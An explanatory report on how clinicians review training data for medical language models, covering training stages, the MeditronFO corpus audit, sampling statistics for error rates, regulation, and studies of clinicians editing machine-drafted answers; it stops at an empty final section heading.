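# Clinician Review of Training Data for Medical Language Models

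## Medical language models and where clinicians enter their training

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the likely next word. A medical language model is one that its developers have trained or adjusted for health tasks, such as explaining a test result or suggesting a diagnosis. Some are specialist systems that hospitals and researchers can download, such as Google's MedGemma. Others are general assistants whose developers do additional work on health. More than 230 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

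Medical language models learn from a training corpus, the collection of texts, questions, answers or ratings that developers give them. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians can help make that corpus. How they can usefully contribute depends on the stage of training, because the form of the data changes between stages.

An invented question makes the stages easier to follow. A 74-year-old woman with chronic kidney disease has nerve pain after shingles. Her creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, is 22 millilitres per minute. What dose of gabapentin should she take?

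The US drug label, St. Mary's Medical Park Pharmacy's *Gabapentin capsules, for oral use* (2025), gives a standard schedule for this kind of pain: 300 mg on the first day, 600 mg on the second, 900 mg on the third, then up to 1,800 mg a day as needed. But the kidneys remove gabapentin from the body, and *Determining Drug Dosing in Adults with Chronic Kidney Disease*, guidance from the US government's kidney institute (NIDDK), explains that prescribers need to know a patient's kidney function before dosing any such medicine. The dosing table in the Texas Vendor Drug Program's *Renal Impairment* gives 200 to 700 mg once daily for a clearance between 15 and 29. An answer that repeats the standard schedule would read well and agree with one part of the label, but it would allow this patient about two and a half times her maximum dose.

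### The training stages

Training begins with pretraining. Developers take a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, start at random values, and feed it very large amounts of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure compares this with the word that actually follows. The penalty, or loss, for that word is

loss = −log p(next word | all the words before it)

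With natural logarithms, a word the model gave a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the total, and a word it gave 90% adds 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the total. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the word that comes next in it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result a base model and notes that it is generally not yet suitable for practical applications. Asked a question about gabapentin, a base model might answer it, or it might continue with three more exam questions.

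Many developers then continue pretraining on medical text. *Advances in Large Language Models for Medicine* (2025) lists patient records, clinical guidelines, textbooks and research papers as the usual material. To build the diagnostic model DxDirector-7B, developers trained the open model Llama-2-7B on 35,000 guideline articles, 16.1 million abstracts and 5 million full papers, plus 500,000 general texts to preserve the model's existing knowledge (*Reverse Physician-AI Relationship*, 2025). Some teams skip this step. Google's researchers added no further medical text at this point for MedGemma because the general mixture behind the underlying model was already large (*MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025).

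During pretraining, the model learns to predict the wording of documents, not to answer the kidney question. One document may contain the standard schedule and another the kidney table. Clinicians can influence which sources are included, but item-level review, in which a person reads each example and accepts, corrects or rejects it, is hardly possible with 21 million papers and abstracts.

Clinician review becomes possible in the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, where developers train the model on example questions and the answers it should give. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset* (Nazar, 2025), a tutorial for clinicians, describes the typical example as having three parts: an instruction ("Answer the question"), an input (the woman with shingles pain) and an output (the dose, with an explanation). Nazar calls this stage "instruction fine-tuning" and uses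 "supervised fine-tuning" for further training on medical text.

The learning rule is essentially the same as in pretraining, except that the text to predict is the answer. Training treats the dataset's answer, called the reference label, as correct even when it is wrong. If the reference label for a patient with failing kidneys is the standard gabapentin schedule, each pass makes the model more likely to give such a patient that schedule.

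In the last stage, the model learns from judgments of answers. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into two groups. One group uses preference data, which records which of two answers a rater judged better, and shifts the model directly towards the preferred answers. The other uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to raise that score, called the reward. Fine-tuning normally comes first. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a paper on the Chinese medical model of the same name, explains that a model without basic abilities explores poorly and may never settle on good answers.

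For a multiple-choice question, the reward can be one point for the right letter. Open questions need more detailed grading, usually with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with points attached. Suppose the rubric for the kidney question gives 6 points for a total of 200 to 700 mg taken once daily and 3 for naming kidney function as the reason, and subtracts 8 for recommending 900 mg a day or more. An answer of "300 mg once daily, because her kidneys clear the drug slowly" earns 9. An answer that mentions her kidneys but recommends the standard schedule earns −5. An LLM judge, a language model that grades in place of a person, can apply such a rubric thousands of times a day. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes this type of training, using criteria with positive and negative points that physicians wrote for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations for testing models. It used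 part of the set for training and kept the hardest conversations for evaluation.

### Where the data comes from

Exam questions are the easiest medical data to obtain because they are public and come with an answer key. MedGemma's text data included roughly 198,500 existing questions, of which 182,806 came from a single collection of Indian medical entrance exams and about 4,000 were consumer health questions. The Baichuan-M2 developers argue that open medical datasets like these lack the complexity of real clinical work. An exam question about gabapentin will give the patient's creatinine clearance, but a patient asking a chatbot about the drug may not know that her creatinine clearance matters.

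Guidelines contain more of what clinicians act on, but they have to be turned into questions. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 14,192 clinical practice guidelines from 16 institutions, one at a time, and instructed it to write ten multiple-choice cases answerable from each.

Patient records are the training data closest to clinical practice, but they are also the hardest to use. In the United States, developers must first de-identify them, either by deleting 18 listed kinds of identifier or by having a qualified expert certify that the risk of re-identification is very small. NORC's *Approaches to Developing Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets and Areas for Future Research* (2026), a review for the US health department, describes de-identification as slow and expensive by hand and unreliable by machine. NORC found 27 public datasets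 for training AI on health records. Eighteen held real data, mostly from acute care, and five of those derived from MIMIC, a well-known hospital database. Only eight of the 27 could be downloaded immediately.

Removing names does not fully protect patient privacy either, because models can memorise parts of their training text and reproduce them. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) gives this as the reason for using no real notes. Its pipeline picks a diagnosis code at random, adds codes that plausibly occur with it, and has a model write a clinical note to fit.

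Notes of this kind are synthetic data, training examples that a model wrote. They have spread partly because of privacy and partly because experts are scarce. Ren and colleagues call data that medical experts wrote or verified the gold standard for fine-tuning, and say that its high cost has led many developers to generate data by machine. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, add that real collections contain few rare diseases and adverse events, while a developer can generate as many synthetic examples of them as the corpus needs. Synthetic cases can also come without a separate labeling step, because a developer who tells the generator to write a case with a clearance of 22 already knows which dosing band applies.

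A common way to generate questions is to show a model five existing ones and ask for a new one like them. Google's team made about 200,000 questions this way for MedGemma, slightly more than the number of existing questions they started from. They took the answers to both sets from a larger "teacher" model, a procedure called distillation. The successor model was trained on a wider mix of sources. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists more than 600,000 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports from an Indian hospital system, 9,809 question-and-answer pairs about simulated patients, and 33,882 synthetic user queries.

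In the MeditronFO corpus of 533,888 examples, a model wrote about 63% of the questions and all of the answers. The team filtered the answers by giving the teacher model eight attempts to match an item's reference label, if it had one, and dropping the item if all eight failed. But for the synthetic items, the same model, gpt-oss-120b, generated the label and acted as the teacher. If it wrongly treated the standard schedule as suitable for the woman with kidney disease, it could write the error into the label, repeat it in the answer and pass the filter. Open-ended questions and synthetic vignettes (short descriptions of hypothetical patients) had no reference label, so the filter did not check them. Nazar advises clinicians that people must fact-check AI-generated examples and look for potentially harmful content.

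### Four things a clinician can do

Clinicians contribute most directly by writing training items themselves. For example, a nephrologist or pharmacist might write a case about a woman with shingles pain, decide whether to state her creatinine clearance or leave it for the model to ask about, and write the answer. These items are expensive, so few corpora include many of them, and developers often use them as seeds from which a model generates more. Nazar describes MedInstruct-52k, a dataset in which a model expanded 167 expert-curated examples into more than 52,000, about 310 for each.

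When correcting, a clinician edits a draft, usually one written by a model. The clinician sees that the draft gives the standard schedule, notices the clearance of 22, changes the dose to 300 mg once daily and adds the reason. This should take less time than writing the answer from scratch, but it exposes the clinician to anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by a suggested answer while checking it.

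Ranking answers takes clinicians less work than writing them. The clinician reads two or more candidate answers and puts the best one first. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) reserves experts for the hard cases. Several models answer the same question, and if their answers differ substantially, medically trained annotators check the facts and rank the candidates. The gabapentin question would probably reach the annotators if one model gave 300 mg a day and another gave 1,800 mg, but it might never reach them if all the models gave the same wrong schedule.

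Finally, a clinician can write the criteria for grading answers, though here too a model often prepares the draft. In *ClinAlign* (2026), doctors edited draft rubrics, which then supplied the reward in reinforcement learning. The developers also drew general principles from the doctors' work and used them to generate rubrics for 16,872 more questions from real users.

These tasks differ in how much of the training one decision affects. Correcting an answer changes one example, while a rubric criterion applies to every answer the model attempts on that question, and a general principle or an instruction to the generator can affect thousands of items. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had four clinicians rewrite the prompts that produced the synthetic questions. One prompt had instructed the generator to avoid outdated treatments. The clinicians narrowed that instruction because a treatment that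 looks outdated in a rich hospital may be appropriate in a clinic with few resources. A mistake in a prompt or rubric affects just as many items as a correct instruction does.

Large developers can also pay for clinician review on a large scale. OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, roughly 2,700 each on average. The company turns their feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria.

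### The case for review as five premises

Supporters of clinician review often present it as obviously desirable in medicine. Set out in full, the argument that it makes models safer needs five premises:

1. Training corpora contain errors that matter clinically. Google's team, for example, removed two public sets of questions about medical images from MedGemma's training data over possible quality problems.
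2. Those errors make the trained models unsafe. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues point to research in which small amounts of incorrect training data did disproportionate damage.
3. Clinicians can find the errors reliably. The pharmacist who opens the gabapentin item has to notice the creatinine clearance, and a colleague who opens it separately should reach the same verdict.
4. Correcting the errors changes the model. NORC's review states as a general rule that models learn better from better and more consistent annotation, but a single repaired answer in a corpus of half a million may have no measurable effect on the doses a model recommends.
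5. The gain is worth the price, compared with what the same money would buy in automated checking, better source material or testing of the finished model.

The argument needs all five premises. A corpus could contain many errors that a model never repeats to a patient, or clinicians could agree perfectly about mistakes too rare to justify their fees. The premises also require different evidence. Reading samples of a corpus can establish the first, but establishing the second and fourth requires training models on different data and measuring downstream safety, meaning how often the trained model gives harmful advice. The following sections test each premise against the relevant studies.

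## What it means for a training corpus to be audited

Testing the first premise, that training corpora contain errors that matter clinically, requires someone to read them. Developers often report that clinicians have already done this, and they tend to call the corpus "audited". In a clinician audit, a health professional checks training data, or the rules that produce it, and the result is recorded. The term covers very different amounts of work. A team can call its corpus clinician-audited whether it asked a doctor to approve a list of guideline websites or paid a panel to read every answer.

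### Four activities called auditing

Some clinicians choose which guidelines, textbooks and question banks the corpus will draw on. Removing a source with outdated doses prevents every faulty question a model would have built from it. In practice, the choice depends a good deal on convenience. For *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), a forerunner of the MeditronFO project, developers collected 46,469 guideline articles from 16 sources. They looked for guidelines that were open-access, in English, formatted consistently enough for software to process, and spread across specialties, audiences and rich and poor settings. None of these criteria concerns whether a guideline is current or correct, and for that the developers relied on the reputation of the institutions that issued the guidelines.

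When a model writes the training items, clinicians can review the generation prompts. They usually read the instructions alongside a few sample outputs, then change the wording. This uses clinicians' time efficiently, but those who approve a prompt cannot tell from it whether the model will still follow it after many thousands of items.

In a sample audit, a clinician reads some of the finished items and records which to accept, which to reject and why. If the sample is random, its rejection rate estimates the rate among the items nobody read. The audit repairs only the sampled items, unless the developers trace the faults to a cause and change the pipeline.

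In full item-level review, a clinician reads every example in the corpus. This is realistic for a few hundred expert-written examples, but one person spending a minute on each of the 533,888 examples in MeditronFO would need almost 8,900 hours.

Whether a team prevents or catches the wrong dose in the gabapentin question depends heavily on which of these it has done. A clinician choosing sources would make sure they include a table of doses for patients with kidney disease. A clinician reviewing prompts might add an instruction to state kidney function whenever the dose depends on it. A clinician reading a sample would notice the wrong dose only if the sample included that item. Only full review guarantees that someone reads the answer, and they could still miss the mistake.

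### Audited and auditable

A corpus is auditable if outsiders can check it because its developers have published the data, the code and each filtering step. An auditable corpus may still not have been audited, since a university could publish half a million examples that no clinician has ever looked at. A company could also employ hundreds of physicians to read its training data but keep both the data and their verdicts secret, so the public would have to trust the result.

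The argument for openness is that people cannot check training data they cannot see. Xavier Theimer-Lienhard, who leads the Meditron work at the Swiss university EPFL, says, "We would never trust a clinician whose training can't be verified". The comparison is partly fair, but patients trust doctors because someone has inspected the medical school and examined the student, not merely because the curriculum is public.

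Few medical models are auditable in this sense. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared their model with twelve others, including Google's MedGemma. Some of the twelve came with their medical training data, but none came with the pipeline that produced it. A clinician with only the data can see that an answer is wrong, but also needs the pipeline to find out whether the fault lay in the source, the prompt, the generating model or a filter. Without knowing this, the clinician cannot find the other items with the same fault.

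Tracing a fault also requires a provenance record, a log of where each item came from and what happened to it. A useful record would give the source document and its date, the version of the prompt, the model that wrote the item, the filters it passed and the verdict of anyone who reviewed it. If a corpus contained the wrong gabapentin dose, a reviewer could use the record to find the source document and every other question built on it.

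MeditronFO goes further than most projects here, but its audit trail has gaps. The prompt for guideline questions includes an instruction to explain each answer "without mentioning the guideline", so the text of an item does not reveal its source. The team published the list of institutions and the code for collecting their pages but not the guideline texts, because many licences forbid redistribution. An outside auditor would have to collect the pages again, and some may have changed. The answers come from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights but undisclosed training data.

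### How MeditronFO's corpus came about

MeditronFO is the best-documented example available, and its pipeline includes three of the four activities. Because the project is open, readers can see which institutions supplied its 14,192 guidelines. Just over half (7,216) come from the website Drugs.com, while Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence supplied 1,656, the World Health Organization 223 and the International Committee of the Red Cross 49. The team asked for ten questions per guideline, whatever its length or authority, so Drugs.com accounts for roughly half of the guideline questions.

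gpt-oss-120b was prompted to base these questions strictly on the guideline and to choose wrong options that reflect common mistakes in practice. It also wrote new exam-style and open-ended questions from existing ones, and new vignettes from cases that clinicians had designed to make models fail.

Before the final run, four clinicians with experience in fields such as humanitarian medicine, paediatrics and surgery read the draft prompts and some sample questions, then rewrote the prompts. They narrowed the rule against outdated treatments and asked for more detail about the setting and the course of the illness. They also removed phrasing that assumed an American patient, excluded some low-quality sources, and stopped requiring questions to be evidence-based, though they kept that requirement for answers. The published prompts reflect their changes and instruct the model to make the timeline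 clear and to mention where people have travelled, which often matters in infectious disease.

The model was supposed to write exactly ten questions per guideline, but it wrote between 11 and 13 for 30% of the guidelines and none for 71 of them. In addition, 16,131 synthetic multiple-choice questions had no answer options. A program can detect these failures, but cases that leave out a relevant travel history are much harder to count. There is no reason to assume that the model followed clinical instructions more faithfully than formatting instructions.

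The pipeline then removed items in three steps:

| Dataset | Before filtering | Overlap with test questions | Malformed | Teacher never matched the label | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing public questions | 216,285 | −4,113 | −214 | −16,420 | 195,538 |
| Synthetic questions modelled on them | 214,648 | −59 | −16,131 | −13,918 | 184,540 |
| Guideline questions | 145,367 | −7 | −3,947 | −11,646 | 129,767 |
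| Synthetic vignettes | 24,061 | −18 | 0 | not applied | 24,043 |
| Total | 600,361 | −4,197 | −20,292 | −41,984 | 533,888 |

The first step, decontamination, removes test questions from the training data to keep the model from scoring well on the later evaluation by remembering them. The software looked for any run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that a training item shared with a test question, compared the two texts more closely, and deleted the item if they were similar enough. This step does not check medical accuracy, so a dangerous answer stays in the corpus unless it resembles a test question.

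The last step, rejection sampling, has more bearing on accuracy. This is the filter that drops an item when all eight of the teacher's attempts miss the reference label, and eight attempts make it a lenient test. If the teacher picks the labelled option with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that the item survives is

P(item kept) = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

A teacher guessing at random among five options has *p* = 0.2, and the filter would keep the item 83% of the time. The filter therefore removes mainly the items on which the teacher consistently chooses an answer other than the label. The published figures fit this. The teacher never reached the label for about 8% of multiple-choice items, and in roughly three-quarters or more of those cases, all its recorded attempts chose the same other option. The filter deletes all of these items, although the label will have been wrong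 in some cases and the teacher in others.

Software made all 66,473 of these removals. The clinicians had shaped what went into the pipeline, but they did not decide which items to remove.

### The trained models

The team fine-tuned six models on the finished corpus. The largest, a Swiss model called Apertus-70B, raised its average score on five medical tests from 48.35% to 54.56%, which closed 40% of its gap to MedGemma-27B. It also gained 10 points on HealthBench, but its answers grew by more than half, and the gain was 4.6 points after adjusting for length. Its score on a standard test of general instruction following fell from 63.4% to 42.9%. Three of the six models showed no clear improvement on the multiple-choice tests.

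Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also retrained Apertus-70B with parts of the corpus left out. Removing the existing public exam questions, which the clinicians' prompts had not shaped, lowered the model's average on the multiple-choice tests by 3.4 points. Removing any one of the synthetic datasets, which those prompts had shaped, lowered it by at most 1.0 point, and even two training runs on the same full corpus differed by 0.65 points.

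This is weak evidence against the clinicians' work, though. Most of those tests come from the same exam collections as the public questions, which gives that material an advantage. Leaving out all three synthetic datasets at once lowered scores more, by 1.8 points on the multiple-choice tests and 4.5 points on AutoMOOVE, an automated comparison of open-ended answers. No run used data from the prompts before the clinicians changed them, so the results cannot isolate the effect of those changes.

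### What sixty items can show

One clinician read 60 items from an earlier version of the corpus, all from the synthetic datasets, and rejected 10. The audit did not cover the existing public questions, which make up more than a third of the final corpus.

The most common fault was ambiguity, which the clinician found in 10 items. Six items had factual errors, four had an unsafe recommendation, and four had a hallucination, meaning content the model had made up. A fault did not always lead to rejection. The clinician marked seven of the exam-style questions as ambiguous but rejected only six. The audit did not cover mismatches between answers and reference labels.

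Ten rejections out of 60 is 16.7%, but another random 60 items would probably have given a different figure. Wilson's method gives the range of underlying rejection rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample:

rate = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed share (10/60), *n* is the number of items (60), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 18.7% plus or minus 9.4 points, or about 9% to 28%. If the final corpus were no better than the version the clinician read, this clinician would reject between about 31,500 and 95,000 of its 338,350 synthetic items. For unsafe recommendations, which appeared in 4 of the 60 items, the interval is 3% to 16%.

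Reading more items narrows the interval, but the size of the corpus does not enter the formula. To estimate a rate near 17% to within two percentage points either way, the clinician would have to read about 1,330 items, whether the corpus held fifty thousand examples or fifty million. The formula also assumes a random draw, so it would not apply to sixty items that someone picked because they looked interesting.

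Even the low-end figure of 9% is high, and the audit is good evidence that synthetic medical data contains errors a clinician would object to. Whether those errors matter clinically depends on the item. An ambiguous exam question may do no harm, but four unsafe recommendations in 60 are hard to dismiss.

In response, the team changed the pipeline to regenerate answers that had been cut off and drop items whose answers never matched the label. Neither change deals directly with ambiguous questions, and the second still misses errors that gpt-oss-120b makes in both the label and the answer.

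For the final version, the team used two LLM judges, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, to screen 200 random rows from each of the four datasets. Weighted by dataset size, the share of the corpus flagged was 12.2% for Gemini and 9.7% for Gemma. The judges differed most on the vignettes, the only dataset that had not gone through rejection sampling, where Gemini flagged 24% of rows and Gemma 9%.

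The judges' results on the clinician's 60 items suggest that these figures are not a reliable error rate for the final corpus, or evidence of an improvement on 16.7%. Each judge identified only three of the six factual errors, two of the four unsafe recommendations and one of the four hallucinations. They did better at detecting that an item had some problem, since Gemini flagged nine of the ten rejected items and Gemma eight. But they also flagged many items that the clinician had accepted, 17 out of 50 for Gemini and 11 out of 50 for Gemma.

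Those false alarms make the later figures difficult to interpret. Gemini flagged 34% of the acceptable items in the audit, and at that rate it would flag about 34% of a flawless corpus, yet it flagged only 12.2% of the final one. Its false-alarm rate on the 60 audited items evidently does not carry over to the new sample, perhaps because the data had improved or the mix of datasets was different. The final corpus does look cleaner by the judges' own standard, since they had flagged 43% and 32% of the audited items. How much cleaner a clinician would find it is unknown, and finding out would require a clinician to read a fresh sample.

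### Why rare dangers need targeted samples

Suppose that a clinician reads a random sample and finds nothing wrong. The corpus might still contain errors that the sample missed. If a fraction *p* of all items is faulty, the chance that *n* random items are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

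When a reader finds no errors in a random sample, the error rate in the whole corpus is probably below three divided by the number of items read. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rate is probably below 1% after 300 clean items and below 0.1% after 3,000. In a corpus the size of MeditronFO's, 0.1% is still 534 items with errors. These limits hold only if the reader catches every error. If clinicians miss half of them, the limit after 300 apparently clean items rises to 2%.

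These limits are tolerable for ambiguous questions but not for errors that could kill someone. Suppose that 50 of MeditronFO's items, fewer than one in 10,000, recommend the standard gabapentin dosing schedule for patients whose kidneys are failing. A clinician who read 3,000 random items would have about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one of them, and would need to read about 32,000 for a 95% chance.

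A targeted sample takes much less reading. The team could search the corpus for items that mention both kidney disease and a drug that the kidneys remove. If the search returned 2,000 items, including all 50 of the dangerous ones, the error rate in that group would be 2.5%, and the clinician would need to read only 120 items for the same 95% chance. Similar searches could find doses for children, drugs in pregnancy, dangerous combinations of medicines, and symptoms that require an ambulance.

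Targeted searches can miss dangerous cases. A search for "kidney disease" misses a case that gives only a creatinine clearance of 22, which is where a model or a tired reader is most likely to make a mistake. Clinicians can search only for dangers they have thought of, so they also need to read some items at random to find the others. They need to report the two samples separately, because an error rate of 2.5% among kidney questions is not an estimate for the whole corpus, and mixing hand-picked dangerous items into a random sample would make the corpus look worse than it is.

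### Where the word stops fitting

The definition is hardest to apply when clinicians have reviewed a corpus's prompts but have read hardly any of its items. MeditronFO was close to this at first. The project's May 2026 page, *Fully Open Meditron*, gives the abstract of the paper's first version, which described "a clinician-audited training corpus" with three "clinician-vetted" synthetic parts. In the limitations section of an earlier version, the developers explained that clinicians had checked three question-and-answer pairs for each prompt template, which left the audit "bounding systematic but not item-level errors".

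That is a fair description of what three items can do. Three samples will reveal a template that goes wrong every time, but they are almost useless for detecting less regular errors. Even if all three are clean, an error rate of 63% is still compatible with the sample. Under the definition above, the clinicians had audited the prompts, but calling the whole corpus clinician-audited invited readers to assume far more. LiGHT, the laboratory behind the project, went further. In June 2026 it advertised "~601k clinician-audited examples" on its page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The later paper reports that one clinician read 60 examples, or about one in every 10,000.

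The revised paper is more careful and lets readers judge how much checking took place, which the word "audited" alone did not. Its abstract states that four clinicians co-authored the generation prompts, and it calls the corpus "reproducible and auditable". It reports the 60-item audit with its rejection rate. It also gives the number of guidelines as 14,192; the first abstract gave 46,469, the size of the whole MEDITRON-70B collection. The revision leaves out the pages from WikiDoc, a medical wiki.

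The 60 items also came from a version that the team has since replaced. An audit result applies to the version the clinician read and can carry over to unchanged items, but nobody has reviewed the answers that the team has regenerated. The old audit was worth doing because it led to improvements, but it would be wrong to cite its results, good or bad, as a measurement of the current corpus. A provenance record that links each verdict to a version of an item would show which verdicts still apply.

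It also matters who reviews the data. In the earlier version of their paper, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues thank a physician review panel within their own laboratory for its clinical auditing. Insiders know the project well and can have a prompt changed quickly. But they also have a stake in the outcome, and people who helped write a prompt are poorly placed to notice what it leaves out. Their review still meets the definition, which requires only a health professional and a recorded result, but it should be labelled an internal audit. Here the result went against the laboratory's interest, which makes it easier to believe than a clean result would have been. Since the corpus is public, a clinician with no connection to EPFL could repeat the audit.

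A corpus screened only by LLM judges does not count as audited, however many rows they screen, because no health professional has looked at the data.

### What regulators ask of training data

In the European Union, the AI Act will make some of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10, *Data and data governance*, requires developers to manage their training, validation and testing data to suit the system's purpose. This includes recording where the data came from and preparing it properly, for example by annotating, labelling and cleaning it. The data must also be relevant, adequately representative and, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete", as quoted by Davenport (2025) in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*.

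That qualification means a developer does not have to prove that every item is correct. But a developer who knows that a clinician rejected one item in six would presumably have to explain what happened next. Article 10 does not require a clinician to read training items, and it sets no sample size.

The duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. This amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to products already covered by European safety law, including medical devices that need outside certification. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their developers significantly change the design.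 A general chatbot will usually fall outside the medical-device rules if its maker does not offer it for a medical purpose, even if millions of people ask it about their prescriptions.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, relies more on disclosure. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe where their data came from and how they established the reference labels, including the procedure clinicians followed if the labels rest on clinical judgment. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers. It also applies only to medical devices, so it does not cover an open research corpus like MeditronFO's unless someone uses the corpus to build one.

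## Writing training examples and correcting machine drafts

Even when a clinician has worked on every item in a corpus, the kinds of errors that remain depend on what the clinician did. A pharmacist may write the answer to the gabapentin question herself, edit a model's draft, or only accept or reject the draft.

### What each kind of work produces

A pharmacist who writes an answer about gabapentin from scratch has to work out the dose from the creatinine clearance, so she cannot carry over a mistake from a model's draft. The main risk is that she leaves something out, such as a warning that the drug causes drowsiness, because she has no draft to prompt her. Google used clinician-written examples to adapt Med-PaLM, an early medical model. When such examples are used as seeds for machine-generated ones, nobody yet knows the best ratio of human to machine examples, according to Nazar.

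A clinician who edits a machine draft produces a corrected answer and a record of the changes. Developers can use the draft and the correction as a pair of worse and better answers. But the clinician will miss some errors, and may leave in advice she would never have written herself.

Accepting or rejecting a draft is the quickest task for a reviewer, but it produces only a verdict. Rejecting a draft with the wrong gabapentin dose keeps the error out of the corpus without teaching the model the right dose. Rejection can also distort the mix of cases. If models make more mistakes about patients with kidney disease, reviewers will reject more of those drafts, and the corpus will have fewer examples of the patients who most need careful dosing.

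*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared writing answers with editing machine drafts. Nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change. Other surgeons in the study then rated the answers without being told how their colleagues had produced them.

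| | Writing | Editing | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Average time when the surgeon changed the draft | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Drafts changed, out of 144 | – | 34 | 51 |
| Average length of final answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Editing took about half as long as writing, but only because the surgeons left 110 of the 144 drafts unchanged. Changing a draft took almost as long as writing an answer. The averages imply that the surgeons spent about 21 seconds on each unchanged draft, which is enough time to read sixty words but hardly enough to look anything up.

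The raters found the edited answers more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. This is evidence in favour of drafts, though the comparison put the writers at a disadvantage. They were unpaid and had many questions to answer, and their answers were about a quarter as long as the edited ones. One of the answers that raters marked as harmful told a patient who had asked about rest after surgery to resume daily activities, with no restrictions. A developer who paid for thorough answers would probably get better ones. The raters could also have guessed from the length which answers a surgeon had written from scratch.

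The surgeons caught some mistakes. One draft assured patients that cataract surgery involves no needle in the eye, and another told them to fast for six hours when two would be enough. But the surgeons also let through advice they disagreed with. One draft said patients could wash their hair after a week, and a surgeon who would have told them to wait two weeks left it because it was "not completely wrong". If that answer went into a training set, it would have a surgeon's approval but wouldn't reflect what the surgeon actually advises.

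Clinicians' own answers vary widely, so an approved draft may be far from what the reviewer would have written. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared models' draft replies to patients with replies that clinicians had written independently. On a set of 100 messages, the best method for adapting small models produced drafts that would have saved about 20% of the editing needed to reach the clinician's version, compared with only 24% for a colleague's reply. The surgeons in India nevertheless accepted three-quarters of their drafts unchanged. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that clinicians accept many answers they would not have given, some of which will be equally good.

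### A dataset of 31,247 checked explanations

The best-known attempt to have experts check machine-written explanations at scale is a Chinese dataset described in *Building a Human-Verified Clinical Reasoning Dataset via a Human-LLM Hybrid Pipeline* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2025). The team started with 3,621 multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, explained the answer to each question, and the team used the explanations to generate new questions. For example, a question about what a drug is for might lead to one about who should not take it. This produced 36,213 questions with answers and explanations.

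Practising physicians and advanced medical trainees then read every item. They scored it 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, based on whether the answer addressed the question, was medically correct and was complete enough. Next, DeepSeek-R1 tried each question again without seeing the edited explanation. If it failed five times, the question went to a panel of experienced clinicians. At least two of them scored the item from 0 to 2 on medical correctness, structure of the reasoning, sufficiency of information, clarity of terminology and clinical usefulness. Finally, at least two experts had to agree on the answer and wording of every item, including those that skipped the panel.

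Reviewers revised weak explanations, or had the model write them again, until the experts agreed, with no fixed number of rounds. The main text does not give the number of experts who took part.

Of the 32,071 explanations that reached the last inspection, the experts left 25,989 (81%) unchanged, modified 5,258 (16%) and discarded 824 (3%). The first two groups make up the 31,247 items counted in the paper's title. The first review had already reduced the generated items from 36,213 to 34,062, and another 1,991 failed all five of the model's attempts. Subtracting those 1,991 leaves exactly 32,071, which suggests that the team dropped them, although the paper describes the panel as repairing such items. In all, the process removed 4,966 of the generated items, or about 14%, compared with 3% at the last inspection alone.

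If the questions that DeepSeek-R1 could not answer were removed, the dataset lost some of its hardest material along with the faulty questions. The re-answering test also has the same weakness as MeditronFO's filter, because the same model wrote and checked the explanations.

The 81% could mean that most of the drafts were good, or that reviewers overlooked many faults. The introduction mentions experiments in which models trained on the checked data beat models trained on unchecked data, but the section for those results is empty.

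The team later used the same method on a larger scale. *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewing 362,130 items in two months and keeping 311,088. The paper gives the same 81%, 16% and 3% as before, and the same 6.4% of questions that the model failed five times. These percentages may not have been measured again, since the starting number of items is also exactly ten times the earlier one.

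Reviewers in the larger project judged that 81% of items required no edits, though no explanation got full marks for the structure of its reasoning. On the scale from 0 to 2, 94.2% of explanations received a 1 and the other 5.8% received a 0. Reviewers were evidently asking whether an explanation was acceptable, which is a reasonable standard for a large corpus but lower than the one a clinician would apply to her own writing. At least two clinicians also approved every item the team kept, which works out to about 3,900 approvals for each of the 160 physicians, or about 90 every working day.

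### Overlooked errors

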